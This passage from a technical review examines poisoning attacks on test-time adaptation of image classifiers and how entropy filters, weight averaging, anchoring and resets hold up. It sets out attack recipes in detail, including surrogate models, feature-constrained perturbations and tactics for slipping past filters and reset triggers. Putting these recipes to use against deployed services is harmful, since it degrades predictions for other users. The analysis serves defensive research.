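Here E(x) is the entropy of the prediction f(x), and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $E_0$ is 0.4 × ln C, which is 0.92 for ten classes and 2.76 for a thousand. The exponential gives more weight to more certain samples. With ten classes, a fully certain sample gets about 2.5 times the weight of a sample at the threshold.

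The second condition, a redundancy check, saves computation by skipping samples that would produce much the same gradient as earlier ones. EATA keeps a moving average m of its past predictions, in which each new batch has a weight of 10%, and skips a sample if the cosine similarity between its prediction and m reaches ε. Niu and colleagues set ε to 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

The redundancy check also limits how far one class can dominate. Suppose the moving average gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. A fully confident prediction then has a similarity of 0.32 to the average and passes. If one class's share of the average rises above about 13%, with the rest spread evenly, the similarity for confident predictions of that class exceeds 0.4 and EATA stops learning from them. So if an attacker pushes all the malicious samples toward one label, EATA will soon skip them.

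Without an attacker, both parts of the filter help. On images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, the entropy threshold lowered the error from TENT's 71.6% to 65.7% and nearly halved the number of samples that needed a gradient. Adding the redundancy check lowered that number further, to 19,121 out of 50,000, and the error to 65.0%.

### SAR's threshold and sharpness-aware updates

SAR, the 2023 method, uses the same entropy threshold without the redundancy check or the extra weight for certain samples. Some samples have low entropy and a large gradient, however, and an entropy threshold lets them through. SAR tries to limit the harm they do by changing the update itself. It minimizes the worst entropy that any small change to the weights could produce:

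$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} E(x;\theta+\epsilon)$$

This favors flat regions of the loss, where a bad update changes the model's behavior less than it would in a steep one. Each sharpness-aware update takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the entropy at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ (0.05 in these experiments) in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, and compute the gradient again there.
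3. Return to the original weights and take the actual step with this second gradient.

Niu and colleagues tested SAR on a stream of images that arrived class by class, which makes adaptation hard. On the network that had collapsed, plain entropy minimization reached 24.6% accuracy, the filter raised this to 31.7%, and the sharpness-aware update raised it to 37.0%. SAR also resets the weights when the average entropy is suspiciously low. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the filter and the sharpness-aware update together keep gradients within a normal range throughout adaptation.

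### SoTTA's confidence threshold and class-balanced memory

Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SoTTA*, designed their method for streams that contain irrelevant inputs, such as unfamiliar objects or random noise. SoTTA measures confidence, the probability of the most likely class, and stores a sample only if its confidence exceeds a preset threshold. The memory holds 64 samples. When a new sample qualifies, SoTTA makes room for it as follows:

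- If the sample's predicted class is not the most common one in the memory, it replaces a random sample from the most common class.
- If it is the most common one, the new sample replaces a random sample of the same class.

SoTTA then adapts only on the memory, using the same sharpness-aware update as SAR. It also computes the batch normalization statistics from the memory and adds them to a moving average. A sample that fails the test therefore affects neither the weights nor the statistics.

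EATA, by contrast, runs the whole batch through the network before deciding which samples to learn from, so the rejected samples have already shifted the mean and variance that the network applies to other users' images.

| Method | What a sample must pass | Can a rejected sample change the weights? | Can it change the statistics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | Entropy below 0.4 ln C, and a prediction unlike the recent average | No | Yes |
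| SAR | Entropy below 0.4 ln C | No | Yes with batch normalization, no with group or layer normalization |
| SoTTA | Confidence above a threshold, then a place in the memory | No | No |

Niu and colleagues recommend SAR for networks with group or layer normalization, which compute statistics separately for each image. But several of the attack tests below use SAR with batch normalization.

The class-balanced memory stops an attacker from filling the memory with a single class, but it could also help an attacker. Suppose benign users of a ten-class service send pictures of only five classes. An attacker who sends confident samples of the other five could gradually fill half the memory, even with a small share of the traffic, if SoTTA doesn't empty the memory between updates.

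### A confident prediction can be wrong

All three filters test how certain the model is, which is different from whether it is right or whether the input is honest. Suppose a model with ten classes puts 99% on a wrong class and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine. The entropy is

$$-0.99\ln 0.99 \;-\; 9 \times \tfrac{0.01}{9}\ln\tfrac{0.01}{9} \;\approx\; 0.01 + 0.07 \;=\; 0.08 .$$

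This is far below EATA's threshold of 0.92 and also below a much stricter threshold that Su and colleagues tried, 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12. EATA would even give this sample 2.3 times the weight of a sample at the 0.92 threshold.

High certainty does limit how much a sample can do, though. If p is the probability of the top class and the other nine share the rest equally, an entropy-lowering step pushes the top class's score up in proportion to

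$$p(1-p)\,\ln\frac{9p}{1-p}.$$

This push shrinks as p approaches 1, because there is little entropy left to remove. The last column of the table multiplies it by EATA's weight:

| Probability of the top class | Entropy | Below 0.92? | Below 0.12? | Push | Push under EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.27 | No | No | 0.64 | 0 |
| 85% | 0.75 | Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.54 | Yes | No | 0.40 | 0.58 |
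| 95% | 0.31 | Yes | No | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.08 | Yes | Yes | 0.07 | 0.16 |

In this simplified setting, an attacker facing EATA would do best with samples that the model misclassifies with about 85 to 90% confidence. The strict threshold admits only predictions with confidence above roughly 98%, whose push is at most 0.10. However, it also limits the push of benign samples, so malicious samples can still make up a large part of each update. The calculation covers only the class scores, while the change in the weights also depends on the image's features.

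### Malicious samples that pass without trying

An attacker may not need to plan for the filter. Park and colleagues ran the Distribution Invading Attack on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious samples in each batch of 200 and plotted the entropy and gradient size of every sample. The attack had no term that rewarded certainty, yet the malicious samples clustered at low entropy and small gradients in both its targeted and indiscriminate forms. Gong and colleagues had chosen confidence as their test because they found that irrelevant images tend to receive lower confidence than benign ones, but these malicious samples didn't follow that pattern.

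Park and colleagues then applied the filters of SoTTA and ETA, which is EATA without its penalty on changes to important weights. Malicious samples made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of the samples that passed, so a malicious sample was at least 70% as likely to pass as a benign one. Sharpness-aware updates are also a poor defense, because they are meant to limit the effect of large gradients and the malicious samples have small ones.

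The success rates of targeted attacks against methods using ordinary batch normalization agree with this:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, no filter | 72.4% | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| ETA | 75.1% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| SAR | 77.4% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| SoTTA | 21.5% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Moving average of statistics, no filter | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |

ETA gave no protection, which is unsurprising because the attack worked through the statistics and ETA filters only the weight update. SAR helped against targeted attacks on ImageNet-C, but under an indiscriminate attack on the same dataset its error was 77.7%, higher than TENT's 72.8%.

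SoTTA did much better, but the last row suggests that its filter was not the main reason. A moving average of the statistics with no filter was more effective on two of the three benchmarks. To measure what the filter contributes, a tester would have to run SoTTA with its moving average but without its confidence threshold.

### An attack designed to get past the filter

Su and colleagues attacked by corrupting the weights, which these filters are supposed to prevent. According to their appendix, they placed malicious batches between benign ones, so under TENT, EATA or SAR the damage has to persist in the weights.

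The attacker's surrogate model starts from the publicly known starting weights. After each malicious batch, the attacker trains it to give the same answers as the service. With h(x; θ) for the service's predicted probabilities and h(x; θ̂) for the surrogate's, the surrogate minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta)\,\|\,h(x;\hat\theta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,h(x;\theta)\big)\Big],$$

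averaged over the attacker's own samples. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. This step requires the service to return probabilities for all the classes. If it returned only labels, the attacker would have to train the surrogate on much less information.

The harm also has to carry over from the attacker's images to other people's. Su and colleagues found that ordinary attack losses produce images whose internal features lie far from those of benign images. A model can then learn something wrong about the malicious images without changing much in how it treats everyone else's. They therefore added a constraint that keeps the features of each altered image close to those of its original:

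$$L_{reg} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal N(\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal N(\tilde\mu_l,\tilde\Sigma_l)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the L feature layers. For each layer, $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ are the mean and covariance of the original image's features across all spatial positions, and $\tilde\mu_l$ and $\tilde\Sigma_l$ are those of the altered image.

The attacker combines this constraint with one of two goals. For the high-entropy goal, the altered image should receive zero probability for its true class and equal probabilities for all the others:

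$$L_{high} = -\sum_{k \ne y} \frac{1}{K-1}\log h_k(\tilde x)$$

Here y is the true class, K is the number of classes and $\tilde x$ is the altered image. With ten classes, an image that fully meets this goal has an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2. TENT updates the model on it, while EATA and SAR skip it.

For the balanced low-entropy goal, the model should confidently choose one particular wrong class, M(y):

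$$L_{low} = -\log h_{M(y)}(\tilde x)$$

The attacker chooses the mapping M so that each true class gets a different wrong one, which keeps the labels evenly spread. Cats might become dogs, for example, while dogs become deer. If the attacker simply pushed each image toward its most probable wrong class, many images could end up in the same class, and methods such as EATA give less weight to a class that appears too often. To build M, the attacker keeps a running record of how much probability the model assigns to every other class on images of each class, and favors mistakes the model is already likely to make.

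To craft a batch, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the altered images through the surrogate and compute the chosen loss and the feature divergence at each layer.
2. Change each pixel by 0.01 of the brightness range in the direction that lowers the combined loss, and keep the total change within 0.3.
3. Increase the penalty on each layer in proportion to its divergence.
4. Repeat these steps 40 times, submit the images, and train the surrogate for 10 steps on the service's answers.

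The limit of 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 that many other tests use. Su and colleagues argue that these changes are less noticeable because the images are already heavily corrupted.

### Switching goals to pass the filter

In the main tests, half of all the inputs were malicious and the images had the highest corruption severity. These are the error rates on benign samples:

| Benchmark | Attack | TENT | EATA | SAR | Frozen model |
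|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | None | 19.7% | 18.0% | 18.9% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | High entropy | 73.9% | 29.7% | 24.6% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Balanced low entropy | 54.1% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | None | 60.3% | 32.2% | 31.6% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | High entropy | 92.1% | 37.9% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Balanced low entropy | 73.9% | 47.3% | 43.3% | 46.2% |

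On CIFAR-10-C, the high-entropy goal worked better against TENT. Against EATA, an attacker who knew about the filter could switch to the low-entropy goal and raise the error from 29.7% to 45.2%, slightly above the frozen model's. When the attacker sent the same number of malicious samples in a short burst, EATA's error rose to 51.0%.

EATA would have seemed safe if tested only against older attacks. The Distribution Invading Attack, adapted to the same restrictions, raised EATA's error on CIFAR-10-C only to 18.9%, and an attack that maximized entropy raised it to 23.4%. Pursuing the low-entropy goal without the feature constraint raised it only to 20.2%, so the constraint accounted for most of the damage.

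The surrogate also mattered. Low-entropy samples raised EATA's error to 52.3% when crafted on the current weights, 45.2% when crafted on the surrogate, and only 23.3% when crafted on the starting weights. Anything that makes the surrogate less accurate, such as withholding the full probabilities, might therefore protect a filtered model more than it would protect TENT. Su and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker may be able to train a good enough surrogate on labels alone.

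SAR's error on CIFAR-10-C stayed below 27% under both goals, although its entropy threshold is the same as EATA's. This may be because EATA gives extra weight to the most certain samples, which helps an attacker whose samples the model misclassifies with high confidence. SAR also has the sharpness-aware update and the reset, and these tests don't separate the effects.

SAR was less resistant on the harder benchmarks, where the attacker did better with the high-entropy goal. SAR's error on CIFAR-100-C reached 56.1%, ten points above the frozen model's. On ImageNet-C, its error rose from 61.3% to 72.6% with the high-entropy goal and to 64.3% with the low-entropy one, compared with 82.1% for the frozen model. A threshold should block samples with very high entropy, so the attacker probably fell short of the high-entropy goal on many samples, leaving their entropy below the threshold. An attacker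 can't assume the low-entropy goal is always best against a filter, but can try both with little effort.

### Poisoning a model that many devices share

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) attacks federated test-time adaptation with the same two goals. In federated adaptation, many devices (clients) adapt copies of a shared model to their own inputs and send the resulting weights or weight changes to a server, which averages them and sends back the new model. The attacker controls one or more clients and sees only the models the server broadcasts.

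To predict how a malicious update will affect the next shared model, the attacker estimates what the other clients will contribute from recent changes in the broadcast models:

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\big(\widehat{\Delta\theta}_{others} + \Delta\theta_a\big)$$

Here $\theta^t$ is the current shared model, $\Delta\theta_a$ is the attacker's update and η is the server's step size. The attacker uses this predicted model to craft samples for either the high-entropy or low-entropy goal, and again keeps the samples' features close to those of ordinary images.

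Iftee and colleagues tested ten clients, including five malicious ones that each altered half of their samples. When the clients used TENT, the high-entropy goal lowered the honest clients' accuracy from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. The low-entropy goal lowered it only to 80.4% and 67.3%. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that the high-entropy goal works better against a model without a filter.

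They write that their samples evade common filters, but they tested only TENT and CoTTA, neither of which filters by entropy. Part of the accuracy loss under CoTTA may also have a cause other than the attack. Honest clients' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 81.8% to 78.5% even when clients did not share updates, although the attack should not have affected them in that case.

A filter may matter less in this setting, because an attacker who fully controls a client can turn off its filter and train on any samples. The honest clients' filters never process those samples, since only the weights leave the device. The server would have to detect or limit the malicious update. A filter could still help if the attacker can feed inputs to a client but can't change its software.

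### What a filter still buys

Filters work well against the problem they were designed for. When Gong and colleagues mixed random noise images into CIFAR-10-C, TENT's accuracy on the benign images fell from 81.0% to 52.1%, while SoTTA reached 80.0% with the noise and 82.2% without it. The filters also add little running time. Niu and colleagues measured 110 seconds for TENT, 114 for EATA and 115 for SAR on 50,000 images, using one graphics processor.

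Against an attacker, the main benefit is that a filter blocks the most damaging samples, so the attacker has to use less effective ones. This is clearest when the attacker controls a smaller share of the inputs. Su and colleagues varied the share on CIFAR-10-C:

| Malicious share | TENT, high entropy | TENT, low entropy | EATA, high entropy | EATA, low entropy | SAR, high entropy | SAR, low entropy |
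|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.2% | 22.4% | 19.6% | 22.2% | 19.3% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 62.2% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 28.3% | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.7% | 45.2% | 24.6% | 26.8% |

With 20% malicious samples, the high-entropy goal raised TENT's error to 62.2%, while EATA's error stayed close to its normal level. EATA did no better than TENT against the low-entropy goal. But an attacker will choose whichever goal does more harm, and in that case the error was 28.3% with EATA, compared with 62.2% with TENT. With the same share of malicious samples, both filtered models also remained far more accurate than the frozen one, so adapting was still worthwhile on average. These figures cover only the attacks that Su and colleagues tried, and a better attack could do more damage.

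A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. Su and colleagues added a threshold of 0.05 × ln K to plain entropy minimization and tested it with half of the inputs malicious. The error under the high-entropy goal fell from 73.9% to 35.9%. Under the low-entropy goal, it fell only from 54.1% to 46.2%, still above the frozen model's 43.8%. Combining the filter with other safeguards reduced the error much further.

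## Averaging, anchoring and resetting the weights

No filter keeps out every malicious sample, so other defenses limit how much the samples that get through can change the weights. These defenses average the weights over time, penalize changes to them, or reset them to their original values. Researchers developed most of these methods to keep a model from accumulating its own errors over long streams of benign inputs. Errors caused by an attacker accumulate in much the same way, so these methods might limit them too.

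### Poisoning that outlasts the attack

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* shows what can happen when nothing keeps the weights near their original values. The attacker knows which adaptation method a service uses but can't see its weights or outputs, so they train a surrogate model on similar images, use it to alter images by up to 32/255 per pixel, and submit those images to the service.

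How the attacker alters the images depends on the method. For Test-Time Training, the attacker makes the surrogate model misclassify an image's rotation at all four angles. Against TENT and RPL, a pseudo-labeling method, the attacker maximizes the entropy of the predictions. DUA keeps a running average of the normalization statistics and updates it one image at a time, so the attacker can simply add random noise to the images, without a surrogate.

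An 18-layer Test-Time Training network classified 61.9% of heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images correctly when frozen. When it adapted, its accuracy fell to 30.9% after 50 poisoned samples and 27.0% after 100. Cong and colleagues also report a 34-point fall, from 76.2% to 41.8%, after only 10 samples. Their introduction attributes it to Test-Time Training, but their results list it under DUA. TENT was harder to attack, and 40 poisoned batches of 200 images lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points on foggy images and 15.2 points on low-contrast ones. The researchers suggest that Test-Time Training is easier to attack because it updates the whole feature extractor, while the other methods change only the normalization layers.

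The damage persisted after the attack but faded as benign images arrived. After 500 benign images, the DUA model scored about 66% on blurred images, whether 50 or 500 poisoned samples had come before them. When 500 poisoned samples came after the 500 benign images instead, it scored 44.4%. Cong and colleagues placed poisoned samples before, after and among benign ones, which may be why later papers describe the attack's timing differently.

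They also tested four defenses, none of which limits how far the weights can move. Reducing the number of brightness levels, randomly resizing and padding the images, and compressing them as JPEG files all failed, even though the attacker had not planned for them. Adversarial training prevented the loss of accuracy under attack, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images and took about 13 times as long per training pass.

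### An averaged teacher and augmented copies

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, proposed CoTTA, which keeps two copies of the network. One, the student, takes the gradient steps. The other, the teacher, has weights θ′ that are a slow average of the student's weights θ:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The teacher supplies both the labels the student learns from and the predictions users receive. Su and colleagues tested averaging as a defense with α = 0.999, which means one update moves the teacher only 0.1% of the way toward the student.

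Averaging delays the damage from an attack but doesn't limit how large it can become. If an attacker shifts the student by a fixed amount and keeps it there, the teacher moves about 10% of the way to the student's new position after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. If the student instead keeps moving at a constant speed, the teacher eventually moves at the same speed, about 1,000 steps behind.

CoTTA also checks its labels against altered copies of the image. It makes N = 32 copies with random changes of color, position, blur and noise, and averages the teacher's predictions on them:

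$$\tilde y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(\mathrm{aug}_i(x);\theta'\big)$$

Averaging predictions over augmented copies of an image could help against an attacker because finely tuned pixel changes often stop working after a small blur or shift. However, CoTTA uses the averaged label only when the original, frozen network is unsure about the image. Otherwise it uses the teacher's direct prediction, because augmentation sometimes made labels worse on easy images. An attacker who has the starting weights could therefore bypass the averaging by finding malicious images on which the frozen network is confidently wrong.

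### Restoring single weights at random

The last part of CoTTA returns a few randomly chosen weights of the student to their original values after every step:

$$M \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad W_{t+1} \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M)\odot W_{t+1}$$

M has one entry per weight. Each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Wang, Fink and colleagues set p to 0.01, so about 1% of the weights return to their original values at each step.

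Without an attacker, all three parts of CoTTA helped. When the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C came one after another, TENT's error was 20.7%. The averaged teacher lowered it to 18.3%, adding augmented copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration lowered it to 16.2%. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-100-C, where TENT's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last, while CoTTA averaged 32.5%.

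### Penalizing changes to important weights

EATA, whose entropy filter is only half of the method, also adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{TTA} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^0\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^0$ is the original value of weight i and λ is the strength of the penalty. Some papers leave out the factor of one half, which only rescales λ. The Fisher information $F_i$ is roughly the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight on ordinary images. It is large for weights whose changes would alter many predictions and close to zero for weights that have little effect on them.

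In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) measured how much this penalty helps over a long run. They built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images in which one corruption slowly fades into another, at three levels of difficulty. On the middle level, a frozen 50-layer network classified 17.3% of images correctly. EATA reached 35.4%, but ETA, the same method without the penalty, collapsed to 1.1%.

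The penalty did not always prevent a decline. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA reached 38.5% on the same level, while the frozen transformer reached 42.0%.

### Resetting all the weights

Press and colleagues proposed a cruder safeguard called RDumb, which adapts with ETA's loss and resets all the weights to their original values every 1,000 steps. On their streams, it outperformed every other method they tried, with 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% accuracy on the easy, medium and hard levels. Despite its teacher and random restoration, CoTTA reached only 14.9%, 7.7% and 1.1%, which was worse than the frozen network on every level.

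SAR, by contrast, resets the weights only when the average entropy of the predictions falls low enough to suggest collapse.

### How far an attacker can push a weight

To compare these mechanisms in a simplified case, suppose an attacker pushes one weight by d in the same direction at every step. Without a safeguard, the weight drifts by nd after n steps. A full reset every N steps limits the drift to Nd, and the average drift over each cycle is about Nd/2.

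For random restoration, let D be the long-run average drift just after a restoration. The next push raises it to D + d, and the share p of weights that CoTTA restores then falls back to zero:

$$D = (1-p)(D+d) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = \frac{1-p}{p}\,d .$$

With a restoration rate p of 1%, the average drift is 99d. Press and colleagues give CoTTA's rate as 0.1%, which would raise the average to 999d. Individual weights can drift further, since at a rate of 1% about one in twenty has gone 300 steps or more without being restored.

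A penalty pulls harder the further a weight has moved. If the attacker's samples pull on the weight with a gradient of size G, the drift stops where the two forces balance:

$$\lambda F_i\,\big|\theta_i-\theta_i^0\big| = G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \big|\theta_i-\theta_i^0\big| = \frac{G}{\lambda F_i}$$

If all weights are equally important ($F_i$ = 1), this limit is G/λ. The penalty and random restoration are closely related. A gradient step with learning rate η moves the weight by d = ηG, so G/λ equals d/(ηλ). If ηλ is 1%, the limit is 100d, which is about the same as the limit from restoring 1% of the weights at each step.

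| Safeguard | Drift under a steady push | With common settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | nd after n steps | No limit |
| Averaged teacher | Grows as fast as the student's, after a delay | About 1,000 steps late at α = 0.999 |
| Random restoration | (1−p)d/p on average | 99d at p = 1% |
| Quadratic penalty | At most G/λ, or G/(λF) with Fisher weights | Depends on λ and F |
| Full reset every N steps | At most Nd | 1,000d at N = 1,000 |
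| Triggered reset | No limit until the trigger fires | Depends on the trigger |

The Fisher penalty lets a weight with an importance of 0.01 move 100 times as far as one with an importance of 1. This is reasonable for preserving average accuracy, because the unimportant weights hardly affect ordinary images. But a targeted attack needs to change the label of only one image, and moving the weights in some directions may matter little on average but a great deal for that image. An attacker who has the starting weights can estimate the importances and aim for those directions. Even with the penalty, Su and colleagues' low-entropy attack, which was broad rather than targeted, raised EATA's error above the frozen model's.

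Small shifts in thousands of weights can add up, so limiting how far the weights move does not limit errors. An attack may also need much less drift than these limits allow. TENT lost 12 to 15 points of accuracy in some of Cong and colleagues' tests after 40 poisoned steps. If each of those steps pushed in the same direction, a reset after 1,000 steps would have come far too late, and random restoration at 1% would have reduced the average drift only from 40d to about 33d. The calculation for random restoration also leaves out the teacher. Once the teacher has drifted, the labels it gives the student may pull restored weights back toward their poisoned values.

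### CoTTA and ROID under attack

CoTTA and ROID both did far better in practice than these limits suggest. ROID mixes a little of the original network's weights back into the adapted ones after every step. If it mixed in 1% each time, the drift would be limited to 99d, the same as the average under random restoration.

Su and colleagues tested both methods with half of all the inputs malicious. On CIFAR-10-C, under the high-entropy and balanced low-entropy attacks that had raised TENT's error to 54% or more, the errors of CoTTA and ROID stayed between 17 and 21%. These are the error rates on benign images when the attacker sent all the malicious samples in a short burst, which was usually the more harmful schedule:

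| Benchmark | Method | No attack | High entropy | Balanced low entropy | Plain attack | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 16.2% | 20.9% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ROID | 15.8% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 18.9% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | CoTTA | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 32.8% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ROID | 28.4% | 31.5% | 32.6% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| ImageNet-C | CoTTA | 62.5% | 64.0% | 65.8% | 72.4% | 82.0% |
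| ImageNet-C | ROID | 50.4% | 57.1% | 56.2% | 59.8% | 82.0% |

The plain attack alters each malicious image so that the starting network misclassifies it. It uses no updated surrogate and doesn't try to keep the image's features close to ordinary ones. It still did more harm on ImageNet-C than the two purpose-built attacks, raising CoTTA's error by 10 points. The purpose-built attacks are therefore probably not close to the worst case, and the small increases on the CIFAR sets may understate what an attacker could do to these two methods.

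To find out which parts give the protection, Su and colleagues added them one at a time to plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C:

| Safeguards | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
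| Random restoration only | 29.7% | 50.7% |

(The paper's table leaves entropy minimization unmarked in the last row, but without any updates there would be nothing to restore.)

Against the low-entropy attack, the threshold cut the error by 8 points, adding augmentation cut it by another 22, and adding averaging cut it by almost 4 more. Random restoration worked well alone against this attack but added nothing to the other three defenses. Su and colleagues report no result for augmentation or averaging alone, so averaging may look weak only because it was added after augmentation had already prevented most of the damage.

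### Planning for the augmentations and the average

Su and colleagues' attack was not fully adaptive because it didn't account for the random augmentations or the slow average. An attacker who knew about both could average gradients over many random augmentations and choose malicious batches that all push the student in the same direction, so that their effects don't cancel out in the teacher.

Nguyen and Nguyen took a small step in this direction by blurring, cropping and flipping their malicious samples, which made their trigger attack about three times as successful against CoTTA. They explain that augmented samples produce consistent gradients, which build up in the average, while gradients from fragile pixel patterns cancel out. But CoTTA's own augmentations may explain its initial resistance better than the averaging does. A teacher with α near 0.999 hardly moves within one batch. The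 attack also works through the statistics that the victim's image shares with the attacker's, and a slow average of the weights does not protect those.

*R.I.P* describes an attack that augmentation makes worse. The attacker collects labeled images of a victim class, submits them without needing to alter any pixels, and repeatedly resubmits the ones the model gets wrong. The model trains on these images with its own wrong labels, and on augmented copies with the same labels, so the boundary of a neighboring class gradually moves into the victim class.

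In these tests, the attacker filled 500 consecutive batches of 64 images. ROID's error, averaged over all classes, rose from 28.4% to 37.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 28.9% to 47.3% on CIFAR-100-C, where the frozen network's error was 39.4%. CoTTA's error rose less, from 31.1% to 34.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 42.6% to 43.8% on CIFAR-100-C. Further tests on a simple model suggest that taking labels from the averaged teacher, as CoTTA does, reduces the damage. Slower averaging also reduced the damage but did not prevent it, and stronger augmentation increased it.

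The two attacks use different kinds of malicious images, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Su and colleagues' finding that augmentation is the most useful safeguard. Su and colleagues' images depend on pixel patterns that a blur or a shift can disrupt, while those in *R.I.P* are ordinary pictures that the model still gets wrong after such changes. An attacker who knows about the augmentation could craft images that the model gets wrong even after augmentation. However, an attacker could not realistically fill the whole stream for 500 batches on most services, and it is unclear how well the *R.I.P* attack works with a smaller share.

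The length of the test also matters. At one severity, CIFAR-10-C has 150,000 images, or 750 batches of 200, over which a teacher with α = 0.999 absorbs only about half of a lasting shift. Averaging would therefore protect less against a longer attack. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeats the CIFAR-10-C stream 100 times without any attacker. Even with a smoothing factor of 0.9999, which makes the teacher update ten times more slowly, CoTTA's accuracy eventually falls below that of a competing technique. Together with CoTTA's collapse on Press and colleagues' streams, this suggests that its good results under attack may not last in a service that runs for months.

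### Attacks that fit between resets

Resets do not protect against an instant attack through the statistics, because the attack does its damage before the reset. TeBN never changes its weights, so it is effectively a model that resets them after every batch, and it was usually the easiest method to attack with the Distribution Invading Attack.

An attack through the weights has to succeed before the next reset. RDumb resets every 1,000 steps, with 64 images per step, so the model processes 64,000 images in each window between resets. If 40 poisoned steps are enough and the attacker begins right after a reset, the model spends up to 96% of the window damaged, although benign images would repair some of the harm. The attacker can repeat the attack after the next reset. A much shorter window would leave less time for the attack, but also less time for the model to benefit from adapting.

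A full reset also helps an attacker who has the public starting weights, because immediately afterward the model's weights are the same as those. At other times, the attacker usually has to guess how far the model has moved, and a bad guess weakens the attack. Su and colleagues' low-entropy attack on EATA did much less damage when they crafted its samples on the starting weights instead of the current ones. An operator could choose the reset times at random and keep them secret, but an attacker who can query the service might recognize a reset from the change in its answers. Averaging and anchoring have a milder form of the same weakness, because they keep the model close to weights that the attacker may know.

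Periodic resets still have an advantage over the other safeguards because each reset removes the effects of any earlier attack, however clever, except those on a moving average of the statistics. An operator who resets on a fixed schedule therefore knows how long poisoned weights can last, without knowing anything about the attacker.

### Deciding when to reset

Recent work tries to reset only when necessary, because a full reset also discards useful adaptation. In one test by Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, RDumb's accuracy fell from 36.9% to 34.0% at a single change of conditions. Their method watches for predictions that concentrate on a few classes. It averages the raw class scores over the batch, converts the result into probabilities $\hat p_k$ and computes

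$$C_t = \sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k ,$$

which rises as the predictions become more concentrated. If $C_t$ exceeds a running average of its own past values, the method resets a share of the layers, starting with those nearest the output. The further $C_t$ is above the average, the more layers it resets.

On the hard level of Press and colleagues' streams, this raised ROID's accuracy from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for resets every 1,000 steps. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets when the entropy or the distribution of the predictions drifts, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than RDumb's on the medium level. Adaptive anchoring is an alternative to resetting. PeTTA, from Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, strengthens its penalty as the weights move away from the original ones. PeTTA beat RDumb at every reset frequency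 they tried, but *R.I.P*, by the same researchers, raised PeTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C from 33.9% to 47.0%.

The papers that propose these triggers evaluate them under changing conditions, but without an attacker. An attacker could manipulate a trigger that depends on the inputs, for example by avoiding setting it off. Su and colleagues' low-entropy attack spreads its wrong labels evenly over the classes, which should keep $C_t$ low. SAR's trigger responds to low average entropy, so an attacker could add high-entropy samples to keep the average up while other samples damage the model. Against Lim and colleagues' method, an attacker could also concentrate the predictions very gradually, so that the running average rises along with the concentration.

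The attacker could instead provoke a reset by filling a batch with confident images of one class. After each reset, Lim and colleagues' method sets its running average to a high value to avoid resetting again too soon. This makes the trigger less sensitive for a period, and the attacker would know when that period begins. Poisoned weights in earlier layers could also remain, because a mild alarm resets only the layers near the output.

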